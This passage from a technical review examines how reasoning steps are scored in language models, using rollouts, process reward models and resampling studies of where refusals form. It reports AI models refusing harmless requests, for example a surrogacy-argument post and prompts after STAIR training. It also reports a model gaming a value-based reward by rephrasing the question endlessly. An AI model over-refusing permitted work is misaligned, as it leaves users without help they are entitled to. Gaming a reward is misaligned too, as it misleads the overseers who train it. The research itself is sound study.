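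In 100 hypothetical rollouts from just after step 2, 90 end in refusal. Each of the 100 is matched with a rollout in which the model writes step 2 again from scratch but all other randomness is the same. Of the matched rollouts, 35 end in refusal and 65 end in help. The new attempt at step 2 therefore prevents at least 55 of the 90 refusals and at most 65. The chance that it would have prevented a given refusal is between 61 and 72 percent. For step 3, the chance is between 8 and 10 percent.

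More rollouts can't narrow these ranges, because nobody can observe what the same random draws would have produced after different text. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), which proposes a method for assigning credit in individual runs, assumes that the draws are entirely fresh once the text has changed. Under that assumption, the figure for step 2 is 65 percent.

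A more familiar way to find the cause of a single event is the "but-for" test used in law, which asks whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. Halpern uses a well-known example to show why this test can fail. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, but it fails the test because the bottle would have broken anyway.

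Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition to handle such cases. In Halpern's modified version, A caused B if three conditions hold:

- A and B both happened.
- B would not have happened if A had been different and some other facts had stayed as they actually were.
- A contains nothing unnecessary, so no part of it would meet the other conditions alone.

The second condition handles the case of Suzy and Billy. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives.

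Reasoning can have backup causes like Billy's throw. Suppose that when step 2 is about something else, the model usually raises the same worry about violence a sentence later, and still refuses in 85 percent of rollouts. Step 2 then raises the refusal rate by only 5 points. By Halpern's definition, step 2 can still be the actual cause, because in this response the worry entered there and no later sentence raised it independently. For a developer who wants fewer refusals, the 5-point difference is more useful than knowing the actual cause, since removing step 2 would prevent few refusals. But the small difference doesn't mean that the worry about violence had little to do with the refusal.

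Li and colleagues describe a different gap, which arises when two choices work together. In their example, a player first chooses between a branch where their last move decides whether they win and a branch where a coin toss decides. A player who moves at random has an even chance of winning on either branch, so the first choice has a value difference of zero. Yet if a player picks the branch decided by the last move and then wins, both choices mattered. Similarly, a model's reasoning might raise the question of whether the user is trying to sabotage someone's computer, then answer it. If the answer is yes, the model refuses, and if it is no, the model helps more readily than before the question came up. When these effects balance, the question gets a score of zero and the answer gets all the blame, though the refusal depended on both.

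Later steps can also undo the effect of an earlier one. In *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, Fatemi and Gowda (2024) require that a cause raise the probability of its effect and that the probability not fall back to its old level before the effect occurs. The probability they use is the lowest chance of the effect that any later actions could produce. For a language model, that would usually be close to zero because some continuation nearly always corrects the mistake, but the requirement also makes sense for average probabilities. Suppose the model misreads "kill", corrects itself so that the chance of refusal drops to 10 percent, and then refuses because of a new worry about hacking. The misreading still has a value difference of −1.10, even though the model recovered from it before refusing.

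### Causing a refusal without being wrong

None of these quantities measures whether a step is true or justified. A step is faulty if a careful reader who knew the request and the policy would reject that step, whatever the model wrote next. He et al. note that human annotators may agree a step is defective even when it has no detectable effect on the outcome. If the model had also written that Python was invented in 1975, which is wrong by more than a decade, the refusal rate would probably have stayed the same.

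The two ideas are easy to confuse. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) train a model to estimate the probability that a step is the first to go wrong, given that all the earlier steps were right. They define going wrong as entering a state from which the reasoning can no longer produce the right answer. Under a strict reading of that definition, neither step 2 nor step 3 has gone wrong, because the model still helps in 10 percent of rollouts after step 2 and in 2 percent after step 3. Only the refusal itself would count, although the probability sounds like a measure of fault and seems to point to step 2.

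Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, distinguish a step's correctness from the chance of eventual success. They had a language model judge whether each step in a mathematical solution was correct, and they separately estimated the chance of success after that step, for example from eight rollouts. They then trained a grader to predict both. In a test of error detection, a grader trained only on correctness did better on early steps, while one trained only on future success did better on later steps. The combined grader beat both on early and later steps alike. The two kinds of label evidently carry different information, even in mathematics, where a wrong step often leads to a wrong answer.

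In safety reasoning, the largest drop in value can more easily fall on a step that contains no error. Suppose that instead of misreading the Python question, the model writes that force-stopping a program can destroy unsaved work, which is true and might belong in a good answer. The model then writes that it can't help with anything that might cause harm, and refuses. Say the refusal rate is 35 percent before the warning about unsaved work, 95 percent after it, and 99 percent after the sentence about harm. The value differences are −1.20 for the accurate warning and −0.08 for the bad inference.

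The score correctly identifies the warning as a cause of the refusal, because once this model has mentioned a risk, it almost always refuses. But the fault is in the model's inference from a small risk to a refusal. More rollouts would only confirm the same two numbers. If training makes the warning less likely, the model may refuse less often because it has stopped noticing risks, while its inference from risk to refusal stays just as bad.

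Comparing sibling steps after the warning could identify the bad inference. Suppose the model sometimes concludes that it should answer and tell the user to save any open work first, and then refuses only 2 percent of the time. That step would have a value of 2.96, compared with 1.02 for the bad inference. But in this example the model writes the better step only about 4 percent of the time, so a search with four siblings would include it in roughly one tree out of seven.

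A harmless phrase can also lead a model to refuse. Suppose the model writes, "Let me check this against the safety guidelines." The sentence makes no false claim and proposes something reasonable, but it may resemble the openings of many refusals in the model's training data. The refusal rate rises from 35 to 75 percent, and the value falls by 0.80.

The phrase does make this model more likely to refuse, so its low score is correct and would be useful to a developer trying to predict refusals. The score is misleading only if read as a judgment on the reasoning. Li and colleagues require a good method to give no credit to actions that had no effect and some credit to every action that had one. The phrase deserves its low score by that standard, which concerns cause, not fault.

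The score can't show whether the sentence's wording or the idea of checking raised the refusal rate. To test this, we could replace the sentence with one that has the same meaning, such as "Is there any risk in answering this?", and run new rollouts. If the refusal rate drops back to about 35 percent, the wording was responsible, and if it stays near 75 percent, the idea was. An ordinary search rarely makes this comparison, because the siblings it samples usually differ in both wording and meaning.

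Stock phrases seem to matter less in mathematics. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) hid parts of a model's reasoning and measured how far the probability of its answer fell. Hiding calculations lowered it more than hiding filler such as "Let me think". That result may not carry over to refusals, and hiding a phrase can miss its effect on what the model writes next. If the phrase about safety guidelines leads the model to write three sentences expressing worry, and we hide the phrase but leave those sentences in place, the model will probably still refuse.

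## Steps blamed or excused for what happens later

A step's rollouts contain only what comes after it, so a mistake gets a good score if the model then fixes it, and a correct step gets a bad score if the model then goes wrong. Both scores may accurately describe the model's chances of reaching a good answer, but they are misleading as judgments of the step itself.

Researchers have measured these errors in mathematics, where an expert can mark the first wrong line of a solution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In one problem, a model must add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. It factors 10,101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. A grader trained on rollout labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. In another problem, the model must subtract two base-3 numbers,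 and it correctly converts one of them, 212, to 23 in base 10. The same grader gave that step only 40.3, even though the model went on to reach the right answer.

In this section, an excused step is a wrong step labeled good, and a blamed step is a correct step labeled bad.

### Why one number can't separate them

Most of the studies below use Math-Shepherd's rule that one success in eight rollouts makes a step right.

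Suppose a step is wrong, but the model recovers from it 10 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts recovers is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent, so the step will probably be labeled correct. If a step is right, but the problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only 10 percent of the time, there is a 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, chance that all eight rollouts fail and the step is labeled wrong.

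The right step and the wrong step both have a value of 0.1, so no rule that uses only the value can tell them apart, even with more rollouts. With 64 rollouts, both steps would almost always get a good label. A stricter rule, such as requiring four successes out of eight, would give both a bad label.

The value difference can help distinguish a wrong step from a right step that also has a low value. If the model's chance of success is 10 percent both before and after a right step, the difference is zero and the step is not blamed. If a wrong step lowers the chance from 60 percent to 10 percent, the difference is −0.5. But when the model nearly always corrects a mistake, the value barely changes, so the value difference does not reveal the mistake either.

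### Rollout labels against human labels

The most informative comparison comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, a different group from the one behind STAIR. The team trained a PRM in the usual way, on rollout labels, and then investigated why it was much worse at locating mistakes than one trained on a smaller set of human labels.

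"The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning" compares graders trained on three sets of step labels, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The first set covers about 860,000 sample solutions, with every step labelled using eight rollouts. For the second, a large general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read each step of the same solutions and judged whether it was correct. The third uses human labels from PRM800K, with about 264,000 samples left after removing overlaps with the tests.

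One of their two tests was ProcessBench, a collection of about 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. A grader gets one accuracy for the solutions with a mistake, where it must pick that step, and another for the solutions without one, where it must report no mistake. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either accuracy is low. In the other test, Best-of-8, a model writes eight solutions to a problem and the grader picks the one it scores highest. Only the final answer of that solution counts.

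| Source of labels | Samples | F1, grade-school problems (GSM8K) | F1, competition problems (MATH) | F1, OlympiadBench | F1, Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

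The grader trained on rollout labels was the best on grade-school problems and by far the worst on the hardest ones. On OlympiadBench, it located the mistake in only 12.7 percent of the faulty solutions. It also flagged a mistake in 58.7 percent of the solutions that had none, compared with 2.9 percent for the grader trained on the judge's labels. We would expect this if many of the rollout labels had marked correct steps as wrong. That can happen on very hard problems because the model often fails no matter how good the solution has been so far.

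The comparison between rollouts and the judge is better controlled than the one between rollouts and humans, because only the labels differ. PRM800K contains different solutions, and its annotators looked for the first mistake, as ProcessBench's did, which may have given the human labels an advantage. Part of the 16-point gap between rollouts and humans may therefore come from the data. Still, the grader trained on human labels did best with less than a third as many samples. It also did best on the olympiad problems, although its labels covered only MATH problems.

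### Why choosing answers hides the fault

Best-of-8 accuracy ranks the three graders in the opposite order, but they are only a point apart. None of them beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2 percent.

Best-of-8 tests whether a grader can pick out a right answer, and overlooking a wrong step can help with that. Suppose one of the eight solutions contains a wrong step but ends with the right answer. A lenient grader may pick it and score a success. A stricter grader marks it down and may instead pick a tidier solution with a wrong answer, which scores worse even though the stricter grader judged the reasoning better.

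Such solutions are common. Zhang and colleagues had people check a random selection of solutions with right answers, and found that a substantial share contained faulty reasoning, with more of them on harder problems. ProcessBench includes 521 solutions of this kind. A grader trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located the mistake in an average of 3.8 percent of them, compared with 38.2 percent for the one trained on PRM800K. (These are averages over four sets of problems, and the grade-school set has only seven such solutions, so they are rough.)

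Zhang and colleagues also checked which step of each solution published graders scored lowest. Four of the graders gave their lowest score to the final step more than 40 percent of the time. The final step usually contains the answer, so these graders were working partly as outcome reward models.

Much of the earlier work on step scoring used best-of-8 as its main test, which helps explain why the problem went unnoticed. STAIR's published tests have the same limitation because they grade the model's final replies. A model could improve greatly on a jailbreak test even if many of its steps were blamed or excused for what happened later.

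### How many labels are wrong, and where

ProcessBench measures rollout labels only indirectly, because a trained grader can be better or worse than the labels it learned from. Xie and colleagues compared rollout labels directly with human labels on the test portion of PRM800K, using seven Qwen models to generate the rollouts. Depending on the model, the rollout labels matched the human labels on 61 to 67 percent of steps. Each label marks a step as right or wrong, so random guessing would match about half.

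Larger models did not produce better labels. A general model with 32 billion parameters matched the human labels on 63.1 percent of steps, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion matched them on 65.5 percent. More rollouts didn't bring the labels close to the human ones either.

The choice of model changes which steps get a bad label. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models label the same 1,000 solutions, and the models agreed on only 79 percent of the steps. On the other 21 percent, one of the two labels must be wrong as a judgment of the step. Agreement was lower for longer solutions, which is discouraging for labeling the output of reasoning models, whose chains of thought can run to hundreds of steps.

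Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, examined where errors occur in step labels made from rollouts. They had a model attempt each ProcessBench question 16 times from scratch and called its success rate the model's self-confidence on that question. They then labelled each step using eight rollouts and compared the first step labelled as wrong with the first mistake that people had marked.

The rollouts put the mistake too early mostly on questions the model could rarely solve. In these cases, a correct step was blamed because the model couldn't finish the solution from there. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the labels that came too late were concentrated on questions it usually solved, because it could repair the first mistake and its rollouts began to fail only after further mistakes. Late labels were spread more evenly across questions for a Llama model that was weaker at mathematics.

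A stronger model can finish more of the correct partial solutions, so fewer correct steps are blamed. But it can also repair more of the faulty ones, so more wrong steps are excused. These opposing effects may be why Xie and colleagues found no benefit from larger models.

On questions the model usually solved, Ding and colleagues found that misplaced rollout labels tended to fall shortly after the real mistake, and that labels farther from it were less common. Knowing roughly where the mistake occurred would help someone reading a long chain of thought, but it is less useful for training, which raises or lowers the probability of one particular step.

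It is not clear how often reasoning models correct their own mistakes. They often write "wait" and recheck their work, but *First Try Matters* (2025) questions whether this fixes much. It found that training on examples full of such reflection made models more accurate mainly by improving their first answer, rather than by teaching them to correct it later. However, the study looked at what happens after a model has proposed an answer, and a model can also fix a slip one line later, long before it has an answer.

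### Repairing the labels

The simplest repair would be to require more successful rollouts before calling a step right, but Zhang and colleagues' graders got steadily worse on both tests as the threshold rose in stages from one success in eight to seven. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a good reason to raise the threshold, showing mathematically that "right" labels are least reliable when they rest on only a few successes. But a higher threshold also blames more right steps, and that probably did more harm than removing the unreliable labels did good.

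Consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge place the first mistake at the same step, worked better. It kept only about 40 percent of the 860,000 samples. A grader trained on those samples did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the filter to 3 million samples, kept half of them, and trained a 7-billion-parameter grader that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge, a model ten times larger that had helped to label the data, scored 61.2 when they asked it to find the mistakes directly, which suggests that the rollouts contributed information the judge lacked. But OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 87.9 by reading the solutions, so in mathematics a good enough reader finds the wrong step more reliably than any of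 the graders trained on rollouts.

To avoid excusing wrong steps, Xie and colleagues had a small model check every rollout that reached the right answer. If a later step explicitly corrected the step under test, the rollout counted as a failure for that step. In the prime factors example, a rollout that included the correction 481 = 13 × 37 and reached the right answer would no longer count in favour of the claim that 481 is prime. This change improved the labels' agreement with human labels for all seven models, in the best case from 61 to 71 percent. The average F1 score of a grader trained on the corrected labels rose from 30.4 to 44.3.

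Discounting self-corrections doesn't help with steps that are blamed for later mistakes. A failed rollout doesn't show whether the step or the later reasoning was at fault, so Xie and colleagues addressed this in training by having the grader score every step in its own training data. They replaced each label that differed from the grader's score by more than a set amount with that score, then trained a new grader on the revised labels. After three rounds, with a smaller permitted difference each time, average F1 reached 57.4, slightly above the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels.

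A grader can improve the labels it learned from when their errors are scattered, because it learns the overall pattern and the stray labels then stand out. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the grader learns the error as part of the pattern, so those labels don't stand out. Xie and colleagues rely on the earlier step, the discounting of self-corrections, to remove enough of the consistent errors first.

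Ding and colleagues used no judge. They trained mainly on questions the model usually solved, where the labels are most reliable. They also divided each step's value by how often the model solved the question from scratch, capping the result at 1. If a model solves a question 50 percent of the time from scratch and 40 percent of the time after a certain step, that step gets 0.8 instead of 0.4. For the last few steps before the first one labelled wrong, they used graded labels instead of a plain "right", because the real mistake is often there. Their grader scored 56.8 with rollouts from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and 59.1 with additional data from two larger models.

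The graders remain less reliable on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, the final grader from Xie and colleagues reported a mistake in about 40 percent of the correct solutions, and the better of the two graders from Ding and colleagues did so in 52 percent.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, stop using rollouts altogether because, they argue, rollouts make a step's score depend on what comes after it. They train a grader on final answers alone, assuming that a final answer is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong. At each point in a solution, the grader estimates the probability that a mistake has already occurred. It is trained so that a weighted average of these estimates, favouring the highest, matches whether the final answer was wrong. When they used only the highest estimate, the grader relied on the end of the solution and gave meaningless scores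 everywhere else. They report better results than other graders trained without step labels. But the assumption fails for right answers reached through wrong steps, which are the cases where Best-of-8 was misleading.

Human labels and capable judges are still useful. The August 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues reported that automatic step labels can be worse than both, and that consensus filtering helps.

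### In defence of rollout scores

All of this counts against using rollout scores to find wrong steps, but researchers disagree about whether a step score should do that. The disagreement is hard to see because both sides use the same term. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use "process reward model" for a model that grades correctness, and others for one that predicts eventual success.

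Setlur and colleagues reward progress, the change in the chance of success, alongside the final answer. They argue that correctness is the wrong target for training because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer, and penalizing those steps could make it worse at finding answers. Rewarding progress improved search accuracy by more than 8 percent over an outcome reward model and let reinforcement learning reach the same accuracy with about a fifth or a sixth of the samples. Earlier graders trained on automatic labels had improved on outcome models by only 1 or 2 percent.

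Their experiments also show that raw values can be badly misleading. When they rewarded steps by the value that a much stronger model assigned to them, the model in training learned to rephrase the question over and over and never solved it. The strong model could solve the problem just as well from a rephrased question, so every rephrasing had a high value, even though the change in value from each one would have been about zero.

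*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels based on the change in value are also better for finding mistakes. They ran 16 rollouts from each step and trained judges that write out an analysis before giving a verdict. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored 53.8 on ProcessBench when trained on labels from the raw value, and 61.9 and 60.5 when trained on two kinds of label based on the change. But a 1.5-billion-parameter judge did about equally well with all three kinds. So did 7-billion-parameter graders that gave a score without any analysis, except that one of the change-based labels made them slightly worse.

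The best of these judges beat the grader that Zhang and colleagues had trained on human labels, although the two aren't strictly comparable because only the judge reasons before it answers. Labels with many errors can still train a good judge, it seems, perhaps because writing out an explanation draws on the judge's existing mathematical knowledge. When a model could discard a step that a judge rejected and try again up to five times, its accuracy on one test rose from 73.3 to as much as 79.0 percent.

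Kazemnejad and colleagues make the best case for rollouts as a training signal. In VinePPO, they sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution. Rollout estimates usually identified the best step, while the network trained to predict values usually did not. The network's errors also grew later in a solution, whereas the rollout estimates became more accurate because less of the outcome was left to chance.

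However, the "right" choice in this test was the step with the highest success rate over 256 rollouts. The test therefore shows that a few rollouts predict the result of many, but not that the step with the highest rate was correct. The success rate over many rollouts is still a reasonable standard for a question about causes.

The errors in this section matter less when the scores are used to find which step caused the outcome than when they are used to find which step was at fault. An excused step does little harm to the final answer, as long as the model corrects itself as reliably in use as it did in the rollouts. A blamed step is a problem for both uses if the score is a raw value, but much less of a problem if the score is a value difference or a comparison between sibling steps.

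### What carries over to refusals

Both errors can occur in safety reasoning for the same reason as in mathematics. If a model first interprets "kill" as violence, but then correctly interprets it as ending a program and helps, the misreading gets a good score. If the model describes the request accurately but refuses because of faulty reasoning later, the accurate description gets a bad score.

The error rates don't carry over, because the figure of 61 to 67 percent depends on the mathematics problems, on Math-Shepherd's rule that one success is enough to count a step as right, and on how often the models tested recover from mistakes. STAIR uses average rewards instead, and its step-level DPO compares sibling steps. That comparison should reduce the number of right steps that are blamed.

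A harmless request that the model almost always refuses is like a very hard problem. Nearly every rollout ends in a refusal, so even the sensible steps have low values. Ding and colleagues could set very hard problems aside and train on the ones their model usually solved. A developer who did the same with refusals would discard the most persistent false refusals, which most need explaining.

Reviewers also often disagree about the correct answer. In the case of the teacher who wants a bot for a debate class, some would help and others would refuse. If the developers change their minds about which is right, the good and bad labels swap throughout the reasoning, even though its text is the same. To count the excused and blamed steps in such a case, someone must first decide which answer was right and which steps were faulty.

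The lack of an answer key also weakens consensus filtering. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the rollouts relied on known answers and the judge relied on reading the steps, so agreement between them was evidence that a label was correct. STAIR uses a model's ratings instead of an answer key. If the rating model and the judge both associate "kill" with violence, they will agree on the wrong step, and the filter will keep the incorrect label.

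Self-correction is the biggest difference. The claim that 481 is prime is false even if the model takes it back, so it makes sense to discount the rollouts that recover from it. But a model might ask itself whether stopping a process could hurt anyone, then conclude that it couldn't, because a process is a program. The worry was reasonable and the model resolved it. A judge looking for later steps that "correct" earlier ones might still count this as a correction and mark the worry as a mistake. A model trained on that label would learn to stop checking whether a request could hurt someone, which it needs to do when a user asks how to blow up a house.

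Some work in mathematics already encourages models to recover from mistakes. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes training a model to prefer continuations that correct a wrong step over ones that build on it. The labelling rules in *Beyond the First Error* mark a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as right if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. Older graders need such rules, since the Math-Shepherd grader accepted only 27 percent of solutions in which the model corrected an earlier mistake, compared with 79 percent of solutions with no mistakes.

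For the Python question, these rules would mark the misreading of "kill" and any conclusion drawn from it as wrong, even though the model later corrects it, and would mark the correction as right. Someone would still have to write down what separates a misreading from a reasonable worry, which is a policy question that can't be answered from rollouts.

Suppose a model starts to work out how to build a bomb, then stops and refuses. A search that grades only final replies gives the earlier steps a good score because the reply is safe. That may be acceptable if nobody outside the company sees the chain of thought, but a user who can read it gets part of what the model refused to provide.

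## What resampling shows about where refusals are decided

To find out whether a sentence caused a refusal, researchers can remove the sentence, have the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning, and count how often the model still refuses. They have run such experiments on refusals, mathematics and other decisions. The results are the best available standard for judging the step scores that a search produces.

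### Replacing one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed the method on mathematics problems. They cut a solution just before a chosen sentence, have the model write a new sentence there, and let it continue to a final answer. They also cut the solution just after the original sentence and let the model continue from that point. With 100 rollouts from each point, they compare the two sets of answers:

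importance(S) = D[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

S is the original sentence and T is its replacement. A is the final answer with S in place, A′ is the final answer with T instead, and p gives the probability of each possible answer. The condition T ≉ S means that only replacements with a different meaning count. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when the sentence makes no difference to the answers.

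With only two outcomes, refusing and helping, the formula becomes simpler. If the model refuses with probability p after a replacement and q after the original sentence, the divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that KL divergence doesn't show whether a step moves the model towards an answer or away from it. For example, if the model refuses 90 percent of the time after the original sentence and 35 percent of the time after a replacement, the divergence is 0.89. It is also 0.89 if the original sentence lowers the refusal rate from 65 percent to 10 percent. The difference between the refusal rates does show the direction, since it is plus 55 points in the first case and minus 55 in the second.

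The condition on meaning matters because a model often writes nearly the same sentence again. For the model that misreads "kill" as violence 95 percent of the time, the misreading seems to add only 4 points to the refusal rate if we accept every replacement, but it adds more than 80 points if we keep only the replacements with a different meaning.

Bogdan and colleagues do this filtering with a small language model that turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers used to compute how similar two sentences are. They discard replacements with a similarity of 0.8 or more, the median for their data. Embeddings capture meaning only roughly, so "The user wants to hurt someone" and "The user doesn't want to hurt anyone" could count as similar because they share most of their words, even though they point to opposite decisions.

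The filter can also leave very little data. In the example, only about 5 of 100 replacements would pass it, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about 10. So the method is noisiest when a model nearly always makes the same mistake, which is also when the unfiltered comparison is most misleading.

One study tested a 14-billion-parameter model on ten problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, using one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work affected the answer more than calculations or recalled facts did.

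An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, gave a different ranking, with calculations mattering most. For example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started towards 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero, then decided in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Rollouts from that sentence reached the correct answer, 19, far more often than rollouts from just before it. The older method missed the sentence's importance because a model that has to answer right after announcing the conversion hasn't done it yet.

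### Tracing refusals sentence by sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted resampling to study refusals in four open models. Three were distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, went through reinforcement learning that included reasoning about written safety policies.

The first experiment tested whether the chain of thought affects refusals at all. It used 1,946 prompts from five standard test sets, ranging from clearly harmful to borderline, plus 500 borderline prompts added for this test. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and then five final answers from each chain. A language model that saw only the request and the final answer scored compliance from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (detailed help).

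If the prompt alone determined the outcome, it wouldn't matter which chain of thought came before the answer. The researchers therefore compared the spread of scores across all answers to a prompt with the spread across answers that followed the same chain of thought.

| Model | Average compliance | Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation, answers after one chain of thought |
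|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Once the chain of thought was complete, GPT-OSS-20B almost always gave the same kind of answer. But its scores varied little to begin with, because it refused most of the prompts every time. The averages also somewhat overstate the effect, since five scores tend to vary less than twenty-five even when they come from the same source.

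The evidence is clearer for individual prompts. One borderline prompt asked for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal, and GPT-OSS-20B's responses were resampled from five chains of thought. The model wrote the post in essentially every rollout from two of the chains and refused in every rollout from the other three. Many reviewers would consider the request harmless, which would make those refusals false refusals.

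To find where in the reasoning a refusal is decided, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts that a model refused about half the time, but for which each finished chain of thought led to a consistent answer. They randomly sampled 32 of these prompts for the distilled Llama model and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. For each prompt, they ran ten rollouts from the prompt alone, ten after the first sentence of the chain of thought, ten after the second, and so on. They didn't filter the resampled sentences by meaning, so the change in compliance rate from one sentence to the next is a difference in value, with compliance as the reward.

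In the Llama model, the outcome often became nearly fixed after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the spread of outcomes narrowed gradually over the whole chain of thought. The researchers published individual chains from three prompts per model, and those from GPT-OSS-20B also changed gradually. These examples matter because an average over many prompts can fall gradually even if each chain switches suddenly, as long as the switches come at different places.

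A closer test of the Llama model's opening sentences ran 15 rollouts from each of several openings. For one plainly harmful request, two openings with almost the same meaning gave average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. Both restated the request without giving a reason for or against helping, and they differed mainly in how they framed it.

The same two openings scored 1.00 and 0.13 in the Qwen model, which was also distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned the link between certain openings and refusal from DeepSeek-R1, but they didn't test DeepSeek-R1 itself. An opening for another request was less decisive. It gave the Llama model an average score of 0.48, so the later sentences still mattered a good deal.

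A value difference would correctly identify these openings as causes of refusals. Whether training should make them less likely is a separate question, because the low score would fall on an accurate sentence.

The experiment's main limit is that Yamaguchi and colleagues traced only prompts with divergent outcomes, so their results don't show where a refusal forms when the model always refuses a prompt. Rollouts from every point on such a prompt end in refusal, so the curve is flat. With ten rollouts per point, a refusal rate near one half has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so only large changes are detectable. The two traced models differ in both size and training, so the contrast between them doesn't prove that distillation causes early decisions.

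### Reasoning that only looks like a decision

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that most reasoning about safety has little effect on the outcome. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and three other reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They cut each chain of thought at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. In most cases, the eight answers already agreed at the 20 percent cut.

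In a separate comparison, the models answered with reasoning turned off. For 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, the model's majority response, whether refusal or compliance, was the same as with reasoning on. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones when it reasoned.

The two studies used different prompts, though this result seems to conflict with the gradual decisions that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in GPT-OSS-20B. For most requests, the outcome is settled before any reasoning, and Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the exceptions. Ri and colleagues also made the model answer at the cut, as in the older method in mathematics, instead of letting it finish its reasoning. Even if the answers at one cut agree, the model could still answer differently later. In most of the models Ri and colleagues tested, compliance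 did tend to rise as more of the reasoning remained.

A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning predicted the eventual refusal or compliance with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 percent. Because that state depends almost entirely on the prompt, it can separate prompts that lead to refusals from prompts that don't, but it can hardly explain why two chains of thought from the same prompt end differently.

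Their most useful result for explaining refusals concerns sentences that appear to change the decision. Three language models labelled each sentence in a sample of reasoning chains as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15 and 34 percent of the chains contained at least one swing between refusal and compliance. The researchers then sampled 100 final answers from before and after each swing.

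Depending on the model, 71 to 92 percent of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters came when at least 95 percent of the answers already agreed. The swings that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the refusal rate in the direction the text suggested. So a reader who attributes a refusal to the sentence where the text turns towards it will usually pick a sentence with no measurable effect, although cutting the reasoning short may hide effects that would have appeared later.

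It is also hard to judge a step's importance from its text in mathematics. Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts after each step and looked for steps that clearly changed the chance of the model's final answer by more than 10 points. In one small model, fewer than 2 percent of steps did. In one chain of thought, two sentences raised the possibility of an earlier error in nearly the same way. The first had no effect on the chance of the model's eventual answer, while the second led the model to find a sign error and raised that chance from 52 to 94 percent. Language models that tried to identify the important steps by reading them did far worse than a second set of rollouts would have.

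Ri and colleagues also trained their four models with STAIR's method, including three rounds of tree search. Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts fell from 86.9 to 53.8 percent, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.0 to 45.3 percent. GPT-OSS-20B's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 44.9 to 68.6 percent, while its compliance with harmful ones barely changed. Phi-4-Reasoning barely changed on either measure.

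The harmless prompts came from tests designed to provoke false refusals, and the results support what Cao and colleagues found with the original STAIR models. Ri and colleagues also report that STAIR, like another method that trains a model on its own reasoning, led to fewer swings, including fewer that affected the answer. They didn't test the step scores separately, so the cause of the reduction remains unknown.

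### Keeping an idea out of the whole chain of thought

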